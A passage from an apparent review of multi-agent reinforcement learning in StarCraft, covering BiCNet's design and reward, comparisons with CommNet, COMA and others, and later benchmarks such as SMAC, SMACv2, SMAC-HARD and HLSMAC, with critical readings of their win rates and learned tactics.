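For $N$ units fighting $M$ enemies, the shared version of BiCNet's reward at each time step is

$$r = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\Delta h_j^{\text{enemy}} - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Delta h_i^{\text{own}},$$

where $\Delta h$ is the health that a unit has lost since the previous step. If three Marines take 12 points off a single enemy and one of them loses 16, the score is 12 − 16/3, or about 6.7. The enemy's score is the exact opposite.

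Usunier, Synnaeve and colleagues (2016) had already used this kind of reward in *Episodic Exploration for Deep Deterministic Policies*, where StarCraft units were rewarded for the damage they inflicted minus the damage they suffered. Each unit makes dozens of decisions in a battle lasting tens of seconds, so a single score at the end would do little to show which decisions mattered.

A shared score has a similar weakness, because it doesn't show which unit earned it. Peng and colleagues therefore gave each unit a local score, which uses the same subtraction but covers only a short list of the friendly and enemy units that unit is currently interacting with.

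BiCNet trains all the units to increase the sum of their scores. If each unit were trained only on its own score, it might not learn to draw an enemy's fire while others attack, because doing so may lower that score. With a summed score, if one unit loses 1 point by drawing fire and two teammates gain 2 points each, the total rises by 3, so training encourages the unit to draw fire.

Peng and colleagues describe the battle as a game between two sides that could both learn, but in their experiments StarCraft's built-in AI controlled the enemy. They trained a separate network to predict the enemy's actions from records of its play, then held the predicted behaviour fixed. This was supervised learning, though the records showed what the enemy did, not what the units should do. The fixed enemy was effectively part of the environment, so the units had to find tactics that worked against an opponent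 that never adapted to them.

### Two earlier ways to coordinate a team

When 15 Marines face 16 enemies, each Marine can move in one of eight directions or attack one of the 16 enemies, which gives it 24 basic commands. The team has $24^{15}$ possible combinations of commands, about $5 \times 10^{20}$, which is too many for a program to compare. But if each Marine chooses without regard to the others, they may spread their fire or get in each other's way.

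Usunier and colleagues had the units choose in turn. Each choice can depend on the commands already given to other units, such as whether four Marines are already aiming at the same enemy. The program then scores at most 15 × 24 = 360 options per decision. Their method, GMEZO (short for "greedy MDP with episodic zero-order optimisation"), also changes how the units explore. It makes one random change to the network at the start of a battle and keeps it until the end, so the units try a different but consistent way of fighting. Most learning methods instead try random individual actions, which in a battle mainly disorganizes the team.

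GMEZO's units learned to focus their fire and partly learned not to waste shots. Usunier and colleagues tried several variants of their network and report that none taught units to move efficiently, for example by retreating when badly hurt. Rewarding damage therefore does not guarantee that units learn hit-and-run, even though the tactic would increase their reward.

CommNet, which Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus (2016) presented in *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation*, lets units exchange information before they choose. Each unit's network first turns its observation into a list of numbers, its hidden state $h$. The unit then receives the average of the others' hidden states,

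$$c_j = \frac{1}{J-1}\sum_{j' \neq j} h_{j'},$$

where $J$ is the number of units, and updates its own. The units can repeat this exchange before acting. Unlike Mordatch and Abbeel's symbols, these messages are continuous, so backpropagation can pass through them without any special technique.

Sukhbaatar and colleagues tested CommNet in simple grid battles between two teams of five. With the simplest of their three kinds of network, CommNet won 44.5% of battles, while units that could not communicate won 34.2%. When the units could see further, CommNet won 73.0% and the units without communication won 60.5%. The reward included a penalty proportional to the enemy team's remaining health, which encouraged the units to attack.

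Averaging hides which unit sent what. For example, two teammates with hidden values of 0.2 and 0.8 produce the same average as two with 0.5 each. Peng and colleagues also objected that CommNet is unsuited to teams with different types of unit because it treats all units symmetrically.

### How BiCNet chooses actions and learns

BiCNet arranges the units in a fixed order and passes information along the line in both directions. A decision takes four steps.

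1. Each unit's network receives an observation that the whole team shares, together with the unit's own local view.
2. The network passes hidden values from the first unit to the last. Each unit combines what it receives with its own information before passing the result on.
3. A second pass runs from the last unit to the first, so every unit receives information from both sides.
4. Each unit combines the two streams and outputs its action.

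In simplified form, with $x_i$ for what unit $i$ observes, the calculation is

$$\overrightarrow{h}_i = f(x_i, \overrightarrow{h}_{i-1}), \qquad \overleftarrow{h}_i = g(x_i, \overleftarrow{h}_{i+1}), \qquad a_i = q(\overrightarrow{h}_i, \overleftarrow{h}_i).$$

This is a bidirectional recurrent network, which normally processes a sequence, such as the words in a sentence, both forwards and backwards. Here it processes the units in a team as the sequence.

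The action $a_i$ consists of three numbers between −1 and 1. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2017) adopted the same design in *Revisiting the Master-Slave Architecture in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, where they describe the numbers as the type of action, the target's relative angle and the target's distance. The network therefore doesn't need a separate output for every enemy it might attack.

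The fixed order helps when several joint plans are equally good. Suppose two Marines are in identical situations, and one should advance while the other retreats, but it doesn't matter which. If they calculate in exactly the same way, they will both advance or both retreat. Their places in the order let them learn a convention, such as having the earlier unit advance.

Units of the same type use the same network weights, so the number of weights doesn't grow with the size of the team. Peng and colleagues typically trained with three units and could then apply the network to larger teams.

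StarCraft doesn't give researchers a differentiable simulation like Mordatch and Abbeel's, so BiCNet uses an actor-critic method, which trains two networks together. The actor chooses the actions. The critic learns from experience to estimate $Q_i$, the total future reward that unit $i$ can expect given the situation and everyone's actions, with later rewards counting for less. The critic is differentiable, so it can show how a small change in an action would affect the estimate. The actor's weights $\theta$ then change in the direction

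$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\partial Q_i}{\partial a_j}\right)\frac{\partial a_j}{\partial \theta}\right].$$

The inner sum adds up the effect of unit $j$'s action on the expected reward of every unit, including unit $j$ itself. Training can therefore teach a unit to help another even when doing so lowers its own reward. During training, the program adds random noise to the actions so that the units try actions the actor would not choose.

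### Why hit-and-run raises the reward

A ranged unit has to reload its weapon after each shot, and it can use that time to move without losing any firepower.

Suppose a ranged unit can shoot an enemy up to 4 squares away, and each shot removes 6 points of health. In each step it can either shoot or move 2 squares, but it can't shoot two steps in a row. The enemy is a melee unit, which has to get close to attack. It moves 1 square per step, and removes 4 points of health in each step that it starts 1 square from the ranged unit. The two start 4 squares apart, and both have enough health to survive ten steps.

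If the ranged unit stands still for ten steps, it shoots five times, while the enemy closes the distance in three steps and attacks in the remaining seven. If the ranged unit alternates between shooting and retreating, it still shoots five times, but the enemy never reaches it because each retreat restores the 1 square the enemy gained during the shot.

| Behaviour over ten steps | Health the enemy loses | Health the unit loses | Total reward |
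|---|---|---|---|
| Stand and shoot | 30 | 28 | 2 |
| Only retreat | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shoot and retreat in turn | 30 | 0 | 30 |

The benefit depends on speed. If a unit of speed $v$ spends one step in every $c$ shooting and the rest retreating, it can hold off an enemy of speed $w$ indefinitely only if

$$(c-1)\,v \geq c\,w.$$

In the example, both sides equal 2. A ranged unit that moved only 1 square per step would delay the enemy but not escape it.

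The actual game has the same basic asymmetry. *StarCraft Micromanagement with Reinforcement Learning and Curriculum Transfer Learning* (Shao, Zhu and Zhao, 2018) lists a firing range of 4 for Marines and 1 for Zealots and Zerglings, which are melee units. A Marine has to wait 15 frames between shots, more than half a second at normal speed.

Their experiments also show how units can learn the tactic gradually. They trained three Goliaths, ranged units with a reach of 5, against six Zealots. The Goliaths died quickly at first, then learned to run away, which stopped the losses but earned nothing. Later they began to attack, and finally they learned to balance attacking with moving. The Goliaths won no battles in the first 1,400 training episodes and won all their test battles after 3,000. This order makes sense under a reward of this kind, because running away is easy to discover and already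 better than being destroyed.

### The five behaviours

The simplest behaviour Peng and colleagues report is moving without colliding. Early in training, units often blocked each other's paths. In battles between three Marines and one strengthened Zergling (a "Super Zergling"), collisions became much rarer after about 50 episodes.

The BiCNet paper illustrates hit-and-run with three Marines fighting a Zealot, but BiCNet also learned the tactic when it controlled only one unit. Hit-and-run alone is therefore not evidence of coordination, since units in a group may simply be applying the same individual habit at the same time. Shao and colleagues also observed hit-and-run in single Goliaths and in groups of Marines, although their units could not send each other messages.

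Cover attacks are better evidence of coordination than hit-and-run, because one unit's retreat is useful only if another unit attacks. Peng and colleagues show a cover attack in a battle between four Dragoons, which are ranged units, and two Ultralisks, which are large melee units.

1. Two Dragoons at the bottom run away from the Ultralisk, while one at the upper right starts shooting at it.
2. The Ultralisk turns to attack the Dragoon that is shooting.
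3. The two Dragoons at the bottom stop running and shoot, which gives cover to the one now under attack.
4. The roles keep rotating until the Ultralisk is dead.

The Ultralisk wastes time going from one target to another while some of the Dragoons keep shooting. This works only if the Ultralisk responds by changing targets, so the tactic may be partly a result of how the built-in AI chooses them.

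Cover attacks appeared only in sufficiently difficult battles. With three Marines against a Zergling, BiCNet learned the tactic only when the Zergling had more than 210 points of health and dealt 4 points of damage. A normal Zergling has 35 health and deals 5 damage. A weaker enemy presumably dies before the Marines need to take turns. The Zergling's speed may also be a reason. Kong and colleagues note that Zerglings move much faster than Marines, so a lone Marine can't regain its distance by running. A team can still benefit if the Marine being chased runs while the others shoot.

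The fourth behaviour is focused fire without overkill, which means aiming no more shots at an enemy than it takes to kill it. According to Usunier and colleagues, a Marine has 40 points of health and each shot removes 6, so killing one takes seven shots. If 15 Marines all fire at the same undamaged enemy Marine, eight shots are wasted. The reward counts only health the enemy loses, so those eight shots earn nothing.

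BiCNet's design made this behaviour easier to learn. The network groups units by location before passing information between them, and Peng and colleagues call this grouping the key factor. In the battle of 15 Marines against 16, they set the group size to six, which produced roughly three groups. Units in a group tended to attack the same one or two enemies, while different groups chose different ones. Six Marines deal at most 36 points of damage in one round of shots, too little to kill an undamaged Marine, so they can't waste shots by all firing at one. Although the designers chose how to group the units, the units still had to learn where to aim.

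The last behaviour involves different types of unit, with two tanks and two Dropships fighting one Ultralisk. A Dropship can't attack, but it can carry up to two ground units through the air. When the Ultralisk attacks one tank, a Dropship carries that tank away, while the other Dropship puts its tank on the ground to shoot. The pairs then swap roles. In this setup, only units of the same type share network weights.

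Peng and colleagues describe their analysis of these tactics as qualitative. They illustrate the tactics with scenes from battles but don't count how often each one occurred. For cover attacks, it would be useful to count how often a unit retreated while the enemy was targeting it and its teammates were shooting, and to compare that with units that had learned separately. The scenes alone show that the behaviour occurred, but not how regular it was or how much it contributed to winning.

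### How often BiCNet won

Peng and colleagues compared BiCNet with other learning methods and with three simple baselines: StarCraft's built-in AI, a rule to attack the weakest enemy, and a rule to attack the closest one. They tested each learned team in 100 games against the built-in AI. The figures are percentages of battles won.

| Battle | Built-in AI | Weakest | Closest | Independent | Fully connected | GMEZO | CommNet | BiCNet |
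|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Marines vs. 30 Zerglings | 100 | 0 | 87.0 | 94.0 | 0.1 | 88.2 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 Marines vs. 5 Marines | 72.0 | 90.0 | 70.0 | 31.1 | 7.6 | 90.9 | 95.0 | 92.0 |
| 15 Marines vs. 16 Marines | 61.0 | 0 | 67.0 | 59.0 | 43.8 | 62.7 | 68.2 | 71.2 |
| 10 Marines vs. 13 Zerglings | 55.0 | 23.0 | 41.0 | 52.2 | 43.0 | 57.0 | 44.0 | 64.0 |
| 15 Wraiths vs. 17 Wraiths | 44.0 | 0 | 30.0 | 31.0 | 46.0 | 42.0 | 47.0 | 53.1 |

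BiCNet led in three of the five battles, tied for first place in one, and came second to CommNet in the other. Its leads are small for the number of games, however. If a team's true win rate is 70%, its result over 100 games has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{100}} \approx 0.046,$$

or nearly 5 percentage points. The difference between two such results has a standard error of about 6.5 points, so BiCNet's 71.2% against CommNet's 68.2% shows little. Its leads over the runner-up in the other two battles, 7.0 and 6.1 points, are each about the size of one standard error. Adding up all three leads gives 16.1 points with a standard error of about 12, which is mild evidence that BiCNet was better overall.

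Figures such as 71.2% can't come from a single set of 100 games, so the entries may be averages over several sets, which would reduce the sampling error. But results also vary between training runs, and the table doesn't show by how much. On the simple grid battle, Sukhbaatar and colleagues trained CommNet five times with each kind of network, and the standard deviation of its win rate was about 12 or 13 points. A second training run could easily have reversed some of the rankings in the table.

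The GMEZO column also needs careful reading, because Peng and colleagues put the method's two main ideas into their own network instead of running the original program. In tests over 1,000 battles, Usunier and colleagues had reported win rates of 100% for 5 Marines against 5, 79% for 15 Marines against 16, and 49% for 15 Wraiths against 17. The first two are higher than BiCNet's results, but the battles may not have been equally hard. When the built-in AI controlled the 15 Marines against 16, it won 81% of the time in Usunier and colleagues' version and only 61% in Peng and colleagues' version.

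The simple rule of attacking the weakest enemy won 90% of the battles between two teams of five Marines, almost as many as BiCNet won. Five Marines can remove only 30 hit points in one round of shots, so they can all aim at one undamaged enemy without wasting any. The same rule never won with 15 Marines or 15 Wraiths, where it wastes many shots and makes the Marines bump into each other. Focused fire alone is easy to program, but the larger battles were harder because the units also had to limit it.

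None of the methods came close to expert play in the hardest battles. Usunier and colleagues report that a human expert can win every time in their versions of the three battles without Zerglings, by focusing fire properly and moving hurt units away. By December 2017, Kong and colleagues had reported better win rates than BiCNet's in the last three battles in the table (82%, 76% and 61%), using a network in which one central agent advises all the others. They took BiCNet's figures from Peng and colleagues, whose code was not yet public.

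### Did the units need to communicate?

BiCNet's largest advantage over independent control was in battles of five Marines against five, where BiCNet won 92.0% and the independent controller won 31.1%. This 61-point difference is too large to be due to chance. Peng and colleagues attribute it to the independent controller's lack of an explicit mechanism for collaboration during training, which makes it hard to direct several units' attacks at one enemy.

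But the independent controller was a weak baseline. It used a model trained for a single agent to control each unit separately, whereas BiCNet's training took account of how each unit's actions affected the others. The two systems therefore differed in both their communication channel and how their units learned, so the 61-point gap can't be credited to communication alone.

Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017) separated these two factors better in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*. They trained units for battles of five Marines against five without letting them exchange messages. Each unit could see only as far as it could shoot, and *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019) later used a similar restriction in its benchmark battles. The units also could not use a game command that makes a unit walk into range and then attack. Even so, teams of independent learners won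 58% or 63% of their battles, depending on the version, about twice the share won by the independent controller in Peng and colleagues' experiment.

Foerster and colleagues then added a critic that had access to the state of the whole battle and was used only during training. Their method, COMA, estimates how much each unit contributed by comparing its action with the alternatives while holding its teammates' actions fixed. For example, if an enemy would have died anyway, a Marine gets little credit for shooting at it. COMA's teams won 81% of battles on average, and the best team won 95%. These units still sent no messages, so a better training signal was enough to produce most of the coordination this battle required.

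Foerster and colleagues programmed Marines with a fixed rule to run into range and attack one enemy at a time. The Marines won 98% of the time with a full view of the battle and 66% with the restricted view. BiCNet's units shared an observation, so they avoided much of the difficulty caused by limited visibility.

Later results support this. *Independent Generative Adversarial Self-Imitation Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (2019) reports that units trained without a central critic won more often than COMA's in both battles tested. Shao and colleagues won 97% of battles with 10 Marines against 13 Zerglings, compared with BiCNet's 64%, although BiCNet did better with 20 Marines against 30 Zerglings (100% to 92.4%). Their units shared network weights but exchanged no messages. Each unit observed summaries of the distances to its teammates and enemies in eight directions.

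That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of communication, because Shao and colleagues helped their units in other ways. They trained the units on a series of increasingly difficult battles and penalized moves in directions where there were no other units. Their attack command also automatically selected the weakest enemy in range, so the units didn't have to learn whom to shoot. Still, the result shows that units can win this battle reliably, and learn hit-and-run, without a message channel.

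Whether BiCNet's units were separate agents is also debatable. Foerster and colleagues class it as a centralised controller because one network with access to the full state of the battle commands every unit. Sukhbaatar and colleagues point out that, when all agents share one reward, a set of communicating controllers can equally well be seen as parts of one larger model. On that view, the values passed between BiCNet's units are internal to a single network, like the values passed between its layers. The division into units still mattered in practice, because the fully connected network, which controlled the whole team without that division, did very badly in two of the five battles.

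### What passed between the units

Peng and colleagues looked for meaning in the values that the units exchanged but found nothing concrete, which they attributed to StarCraft's high variability. They had no equivalent of Mordatch and Abbeel's list of words for colours and actions. The values were also harder to interpret than words because training did not require them to be discrete, few in number or reusable.

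They therefore studied the channel in a much simpler game. Each agent sees only one random number and has to output the sum of everybody's numbers. Its reward depends on how close it gets. An agent that receives no information from the others can't do this reliably, so communication is clearly useful in this game.

A worked example shows how a two-way channel can solve it. Suppose three agents see 4, −1 and 6. In the forward direction, the first agent passes on 4, and the second adds its own number and passes on 3. In the backward direction, the third passes on 6, and the second adds its own number and passes on 5.

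| Agent | Own number | Received from earlier agents | Received from later agents | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | – | 5 | 9 |
| 2 | −1 | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | – | 9 |

With a channel in only one direction, the first agent would never learn the other two numbers.

After training, the first agent tended to pass a higher value to the second when it saw a higher number. The second agent tended to pass the third a value that rose with the sum of the first two numbers. Peng and colleagues conclude that the senders had learned to give the receivers the information they needed.

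The game shows that BiCNet's channel can carry useful information when agents have no other way to get it. In StarCraft, however, the units already shared an observation of the battle. They may have used the channel to agree on targets and roles, or they may have worked out most of this from what they could all see. Scrambling the exchanged values during training, as Lowe and colleagues later did with the messages in their matrix games, would help distinguish these possibilities.

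## Do the StarCraft tactics depend on a predictable enemy?

BiCNet's cover attack relied on the built-in AI changing targets, so an enemy that stuck to one target might have defeated it. Later researchers varied the enemy, but they used StarCraft II, the sequel to BiCNet's game, and mostly other learning methods, so their results apply to BiCNet only by analogy.

### Battles designed around a tactic

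Much of this work uses the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a 2019 benchmark of 14 battles. Each unit is a separate agent that can see up to a distance of 9 and shoot up to a distance of 6, but can't send messages. The designers switched off the feature that makes idle units fire back automatically, so the learning units had to find their own tactics. A battle that runs out of time counts as a defeat.

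The designers chose battles that call for particular techniques. In one, six Zealots have to block a narrow passage against 24 Zerglings. In another, three ranged Stalkers face five Zealots, melee units that are strong against Stalkers. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* calls kiting (hit-and-run) "the only winning strategy" in that battle.

SMAC does not reward kiting directly. According to *SMAClite* (Michalski, Christianos and Albrecht, 2023), a SMAC team earns points for the health and shields it removes, 10 more for each enemy killed and 200 for winning, and the total is then rescaled to a maximum of about 20. Five Zealots have 750 points of health and shields, so after rescaling, removing all of it is worth 15 points, the five kills 1 point in total and victory 4. Unlike BiCNet's reward, SMAC's subtracts nothing when the team's own units are hurt. Kiting raises the team's score because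 it keeps the Stalkers alive long enough to go on shooting.

If kiting is the only way to win, a team that wins regularly must have learned it. That would show that the learning method can find a difficult tactic. The Stalkers have to keep kiting for at least 100 time steps, and networks without a memory did not learn it well, probably because a unit doesn't observe how long its weapon still needs to reload and so has to remember when it last fired. But the designers already knew the tactic and built the battle around it. A win also doesn't show that the Stalkers would kite a different enemy, or from a different starting position.

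### Scripts that win without looking

SMAC's battles always begin with the same units in the same places. If the game also responded to the same actions in the same way every time, a team would not need to observe anything. Write $s_t$ for the state of the battle at step $t$ and $\mathbf{a}_t$ for the actions of all the units. With a fixed start $s_0$ and a rule without randomness,

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t),$$

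the list of actions $\mathbf{a}_0, \mathbf{a}_1, \mathbf{a}_2, \dots$ settles the whole battle. The best possible play is then a fixed list, which each unit could learn by heart.

Ellis, Cook and colleagues tested how close SMAC comes to this in *SMACv2*. They trained open-loop policies, which receive only the time step and the identity of the agent they control, and compared them with policies that had the usual observations. They used two popular learning methods, QMIX and MAPPO. QMIX estimates the value of each unit's actions and combines the estimates into a value for the team. MAPPO adjusts the policies directly, using a critic that receives information about the whole battle during training.

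| How the open-loop policies did | Battles |
|---|---|
| As well as full policies (MAPPO) | 2 Stalkers and 3 Zealots on each side; 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots on each side; the same with a Colossus added; 20 Zerglings and 4 Banelings on each side |
| High win rates, but clearly below full policies | 8 Marines against 9; 27 Marines against 30 |
| No good policy with either method | 5 Marines against 6; 6 Hydralisks against 8 Zealots; 6 Zealots against 24 Zerglings; 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots against 3 Stalkers and 6 Zealots |

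Overall, the open-loop policies did significantly worse than the full ones, but training failed to produce a good open-loop policy in only four battles, those in the last row.

An open-loop agent can't see its teammates, which matters for any claim about teamwork. Suppose every Marine's script is to fire at enemy 3 from step 12 to step 15. The team focuses its fire and looks well coordinated in a replay, but no Marine is responding to another. Their actions fit together because the scripts were adjusted jointly during training.

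The open-loop policies still received the game's list of available actions, which showed each unit which enemies it could shoot at that moment. A unit could therefore learn a simple reaction, such as attacking enemy 3 when possible and enemy 4 otherwise. The success of the open-loop policies also doesn't prove that the full policies didn't use their observations. The full policies may have reacted to events even in battles where a script would have been enough.

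Ellis and colleagues studied this second problem by training a new network to predict the values that a trained QMIX team assigned to its situation, while hiding various observations. For the three Stalkers against five Zealots, the typical error was 3.7% of the average value with everything about the units hidden and 2.5% with nothing hidden. The 3.7% error was the smallest with everything hidden among the nine battles they examined, so the kiting battle seems to unfold in much the same way each time. But they plot no open-loop results for it, and predictable values don't guarantee that a script can win. With six Zealots against 24 Zerglings, the error with everything hidden was only 7.8%, yet the open-loop policies failed.

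SMACv2, their revised benchmark, removes the fixed start. Before each battle, the program draws each team's units at random from three types. It then places the two teams in mirrored random positions, or puts the learning team in the middle with enemies on all sides. Unit types also have different ranges, as in the normal game. Open-loop policies did not learn to play any of these battles well. QMIX and MAPPO won roughly half their battles when the sides were equal in number, but very few when 20 units faced 23. Full policies can therefore learn to react to the situation when they have to, although they win less often than in SMAC, where top methods win nearly every battle.

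Ellis and colleagues also created a version in which teammates need each other's information. Only the first unit to spot an enemy can see it for the rest of the battle, so the others have to infer where it is from what that unit does. With six units against five, QMIX and MAPPO struggled to reach even modest win rates. When every unit could see the enemies in its range, the same algorithms nearly solved some of these battles. The units had no message channel and did not learn to signal through their movements instead.

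### An enemy army with one order

SMAC officially sets the built-in AI to "very difficult". Michalski and colleagues doubted that the enemy units played at this level, because their behaviour looked very simple. They ran three SMAC battles in which the learning side acted at random, using the same random seed each time and changing only the difficulty level. The rewards were identical to at least the tenth decimal place. When they then removed the AI player from the game, the enemy units still behaved in exactly the same way.

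They concluded that the built-in AI in SMAC never gives the enemy units any orders. Each map instead contains a single hand-written order to advance towards a certain point, usually where the learning team starts, and attack anything on the way. The enemy units choose their own targets automatically, so they respond to the learning team's actions. But nothing coordinates them, and they never retreat, regroup or change their plan.

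Kiting works very well against an enemy like this. Zealots that attack whatever is near them will keep chasing Stalkers they can't catch, whereas a human player might pull the Zealots back or try to surround the Stalkers.

Michalski and colleagues' experiments suggest that the learned behaviour was also sensitive to details of the game. They built SMAClite, a simplified copy of SMAC in which the enemy gets the same single order, and trained three Stalkers there against five Zealots. The Stalkers scored 18.1 in SMAClite but only 9.3 when moved to SMAC without further training. They had scored 3.1 in SMAC at the start of training, so part of the skill carried over. Unlike in SMAC, attacks in SMAClite take effect instantly, without an animation, which Michalski and colleagues believe makes kiting much harder.

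### Changing the enemy's script

*SMAC-Hard* (Deng, Yu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark that replaces the single order with several enemy strategies but otherwise keeps SMAC's battles, observations and actions. The researchers used language models to help write the strategies as Python scripts, and the game picks one at random.

One battle, with two Marines against one Zealot, is close to a direct test of cover attacks. In SMAC, the Zealot goes after whichever Marine is attacking it, so the Marines learn to take turns and keep it running back and forth, much as BiCNet's Dragoons did with the Ultralisk. This tactic depends on how the enemy chooses its targets, and in SMAC-HARD the Zealot sticks to one Marine. The Marines can still win if the one being chased keeps running while the other shoots, but none of the five learning methods that Deng and colleagues trained on this version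 ever won. The chased Marine has to move precisely for the whole battle, so the methods may have failed because this is difficult to learn, rather than because they are incapable of learning it.

Deng and colleagues also ran a simpler experiment with 10 Marines against 11. QMIX and MAPPO reached perfect or near-perfect win rates within 2 million time steps, both against an enemy that always attacked the nearest Marine and against one that always attacked the weakest. When the enemy chose between the two strategies at random, QMIX won 37% of battles and MAPPO 39%.

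The enemy's two strategies call for opposite responses. If the enemy attacks the nearest Marine, a badly hurt Marine should step back. If it attacks the weakest, the hurt Marine should move forward and draw fire while the others shoot. If the enemy chooses between these strategies at random, the team first has to work out which one it is facing.

That makes the task harder but doesn't explain why the results were so low. Suppose the enemy picks its strategy once per battle, with equal odds. A team that always prepared for the nearest-Marine strategy would win nearly all of those battles, and so about half overall, even if it lost the rest. The trained teams did worse than that, so training failed to find an available better policy within 2 million steps.

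In another test, Deng and colleagues trained teams on SMAC's default enemy for 10 million steps, then tested them on SMAC-HARD without further training. All four methods they tried had a win rate of zero in 12 of the 23 battles. Deng and colleagues conclude that the teams had learned opportunistic tactics tailored to one opponent. But some teams may have failed simply because they had partly memorized the timing of a battle and the enemy arrived later or by another route, even if their tactics would still work.

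Kiting was the main exception. The table gives win rates for three Stalkers against five Zealots, all measured against SMAC-HARD's mixed enemies.

| Enemy during training | QMIX | QPLEX | MAPPO | HAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMAC's default enemy | 53% | 86% | 54% | 0% |
| SMAC-HARD's mixed enemies | 34% | 50% | 94% | 0% |

Three of the four methods produced teams that could beat enemies they had never met. Deng and colleagues attribute this to strict kiting, which the Stalkers must learn to win this battle. They say three Stalkers can beat three Zealots by attacking aggressively, which works less well against other enemies. Teams trained on that easier battle won only 34% to 41% of the time in the same test. The explanation makes sense, because kiting relies on range and speed more than on how the enemy picks its targets. But QMIX did better with four Zealots (75%) than with five, which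 does not fit the pattern, and Deng and colleagues did not measure how much the Stalkers kited.

QMIX and QPLEX did better after training on the default enemy than after training on mixed enemies. A predictable enemy may have made kiting easier to discover, which was then useful against other enemies. MAPPO shows the opposite pattern, so this isn't a general rule.

Researchers have since adopted these harder tests alongside the original SMAC. *MARPO* (2025) notes that SMAC's lack of varied opponents often leads to overfitting, and tests its method on both SMAC and SMAC-HARD. *Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses SMAC-HARD's mixed enemies, including the five Zealots. *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses SMAC and SMACv2.

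### Winning without the intended stratagem

*HLSMAC* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents 12 StarCraft II battles based on the Thirty-Six Stratagems, a classical Chinese collection of military ruses. In "Besiege Wei to Rescue Zhao", 14 enemy units are attacking the team's main building, and the team's seven Zealots are too far away to save it. The intended solution is to threaten the enemy's base. As soon as the Zealots come near it, all the enemy units turn back, and they arrive in scattered groups that the Zealots can defeat.

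These enemies behave in more complicated ways than SMAC's, but they are still predictable, because they turn back according to a rule the designers wrote. A team that learned this stratagem would have learned to trigger that rule, and might do badly against an enemy that left a few units behind.

Hong and colleagues trained 21 learning algorithms on each battle. Nearly 80% of the 252 pairings of algorithm and battle produced no wins. The battles are hard, but Hong and colleagues also used each algorithm's default settings and trained for only 2 million steps, a fifth of what Ellis and colleagues used for SMACv2. With more training or tuning, some of the winless pairings might have produced wins. Agents based on GPT-3.5 also failed in every battle, but that language model was already old at the time, so its failure is weak evidence about current ones.

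An algorithm can also win without using the intended tactic. In "Secretly March to Chencang", four enemy Hellbats advance on the team's base, and its 16 Zerglings are supposed to burrow underground or take another route, then attack the enemy's base. The RIIT algorithm won 93% of these battles, but Hong and colleagues watched the replays and found that its Zerglings were not following the stratagem.

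Hong and colleagues expected most methods to fail unless they followed the intended stratagem, just as SMAC's designers expected only kiting to beat the five Zealots. RIIT's result shows that such expectations can be wrong. A high win rate in a battle designed for a particular tactic therefore does not prove that the team uses it.

In another battle, the team has to lower its Supply Depots (buildings that can sink into the ground) to let enemy Zerglings in, then raise them to trap the Zerglings inside. Human experts lowered and raised the depots once each, while the learned teams usually did so hundreds of times. Some of them still won, including one that won 84% of its battles. This difference from the experts isn't visible in the win rate, but the count doesn't show whether the trap contributed to those wins.

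### Opponents that learn

An enemy that also learns is harder to exploit, because it can adapt once the other side finds a weakness. One way to provide such an enemy is self-play, in which agents train against current or earlier versions of themselves. OpenAI Five learned the team game Dota 2 this way and beat the human world champions in 2019, which shows that skills learned through self-play can work against opponents that were not part of the training.

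In *StarCraft+*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) let two learning teams fight each other in SMAC-style battles. They tested every pairing of eight algorithms in seven battles with equal armies, and both teams kept learning for 10 million steps. Win rates rose and fell as each side adjusted to the other, and no algorithm was best in all seven battles. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that no fixed strategy can guarantee consistent victory, whereas in SMAC many algorithms win nearly every time.

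When one team wins, the other loses, so the average win rate in a tournament can't exceed 50%, however skilled the teams are. This partly explains the contrast with SMAC, and it means that a lower win rate isn't evidence of worse tactics. The fluctuations in win rate are more informative, because they suggest that strategies that worked at one stage stopped working later. But win rates don't show which tactics the teams adopted or abandoned.

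Designers still influence the tactics when the opponent is learning too. Li and colleagues penalized both teams if neither had destroyed the other by the time limit, to discourage them from avoiding the fight.

*SLICR* (2026) takes an intermediate approach: it trains enemy teams for SMAC-HARD with several algorithms, then stops their learning and uses them as a set of fixed opponents. Their behavior doesn't depend on what a script writer thought of, and because they no longer change, researchers can compare different teams against the same opponents.

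### Counting tactics instead of watching replays

Most descriptions of learned tactics come from people watching the game. Michalski and colleagues report, for example, that the Stalkers in SMAClite kited the Zealots around the map and that the most badly hurt Stalker stood behind the other two. The Stalkers became careless when few Zealots were left, probably because the reward has no penalty for dying. Michalski and colleagues call these accounts "simply our interpretations". Like the scenes from BiCNet's battles, they don't show how regularly the units behaved this way, or whether untrained units would sometimes do the same by accident.

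In *Co-Evolving Complexity*, Hill (2025) counted tactics in a much simpler game. Four defenders stand at one end of a grid with ten lanes. They can move sideways, shoot down their own lane, heal themselves or use a special ability. A learning attacker creates enemy units at the other end and chooses their lane, health, speed and other traits. The units follow a fixed rule, moving forward and attacking any defender in range. The attacker wins if a unit gets through or a defender dies.

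Hill defined a pattern for each of four tactics and counted how often it occurred. Defenders focus when several of them gather in one lane to concentrate their fire, and spread when they cover different lanes. The attacker flanks by threatening both sides of the board at once, and shields a dangerous unit by placing a sturdy one in front of it.

After 500 training episodes, Hill compared the trained agents with agents that acted at random and with defenders that had trained against a random attacker. Each figure is an average over 100 runs. The last column divides Hill's counts by episode length, because a tactic has more chances to appear in a longer episode.

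| Who learned | Steps per episode | Episodes with focusing | Episodes with spreading | Uses of spreading per 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker and defenders | 83 | 81.4% | 92.6% | 4.3 |
| Defenders only | 216 | 9.3% | 13.2% | 0.09 |
| Nobody | 19 | 0.5% | 0.8% | 0.05 |

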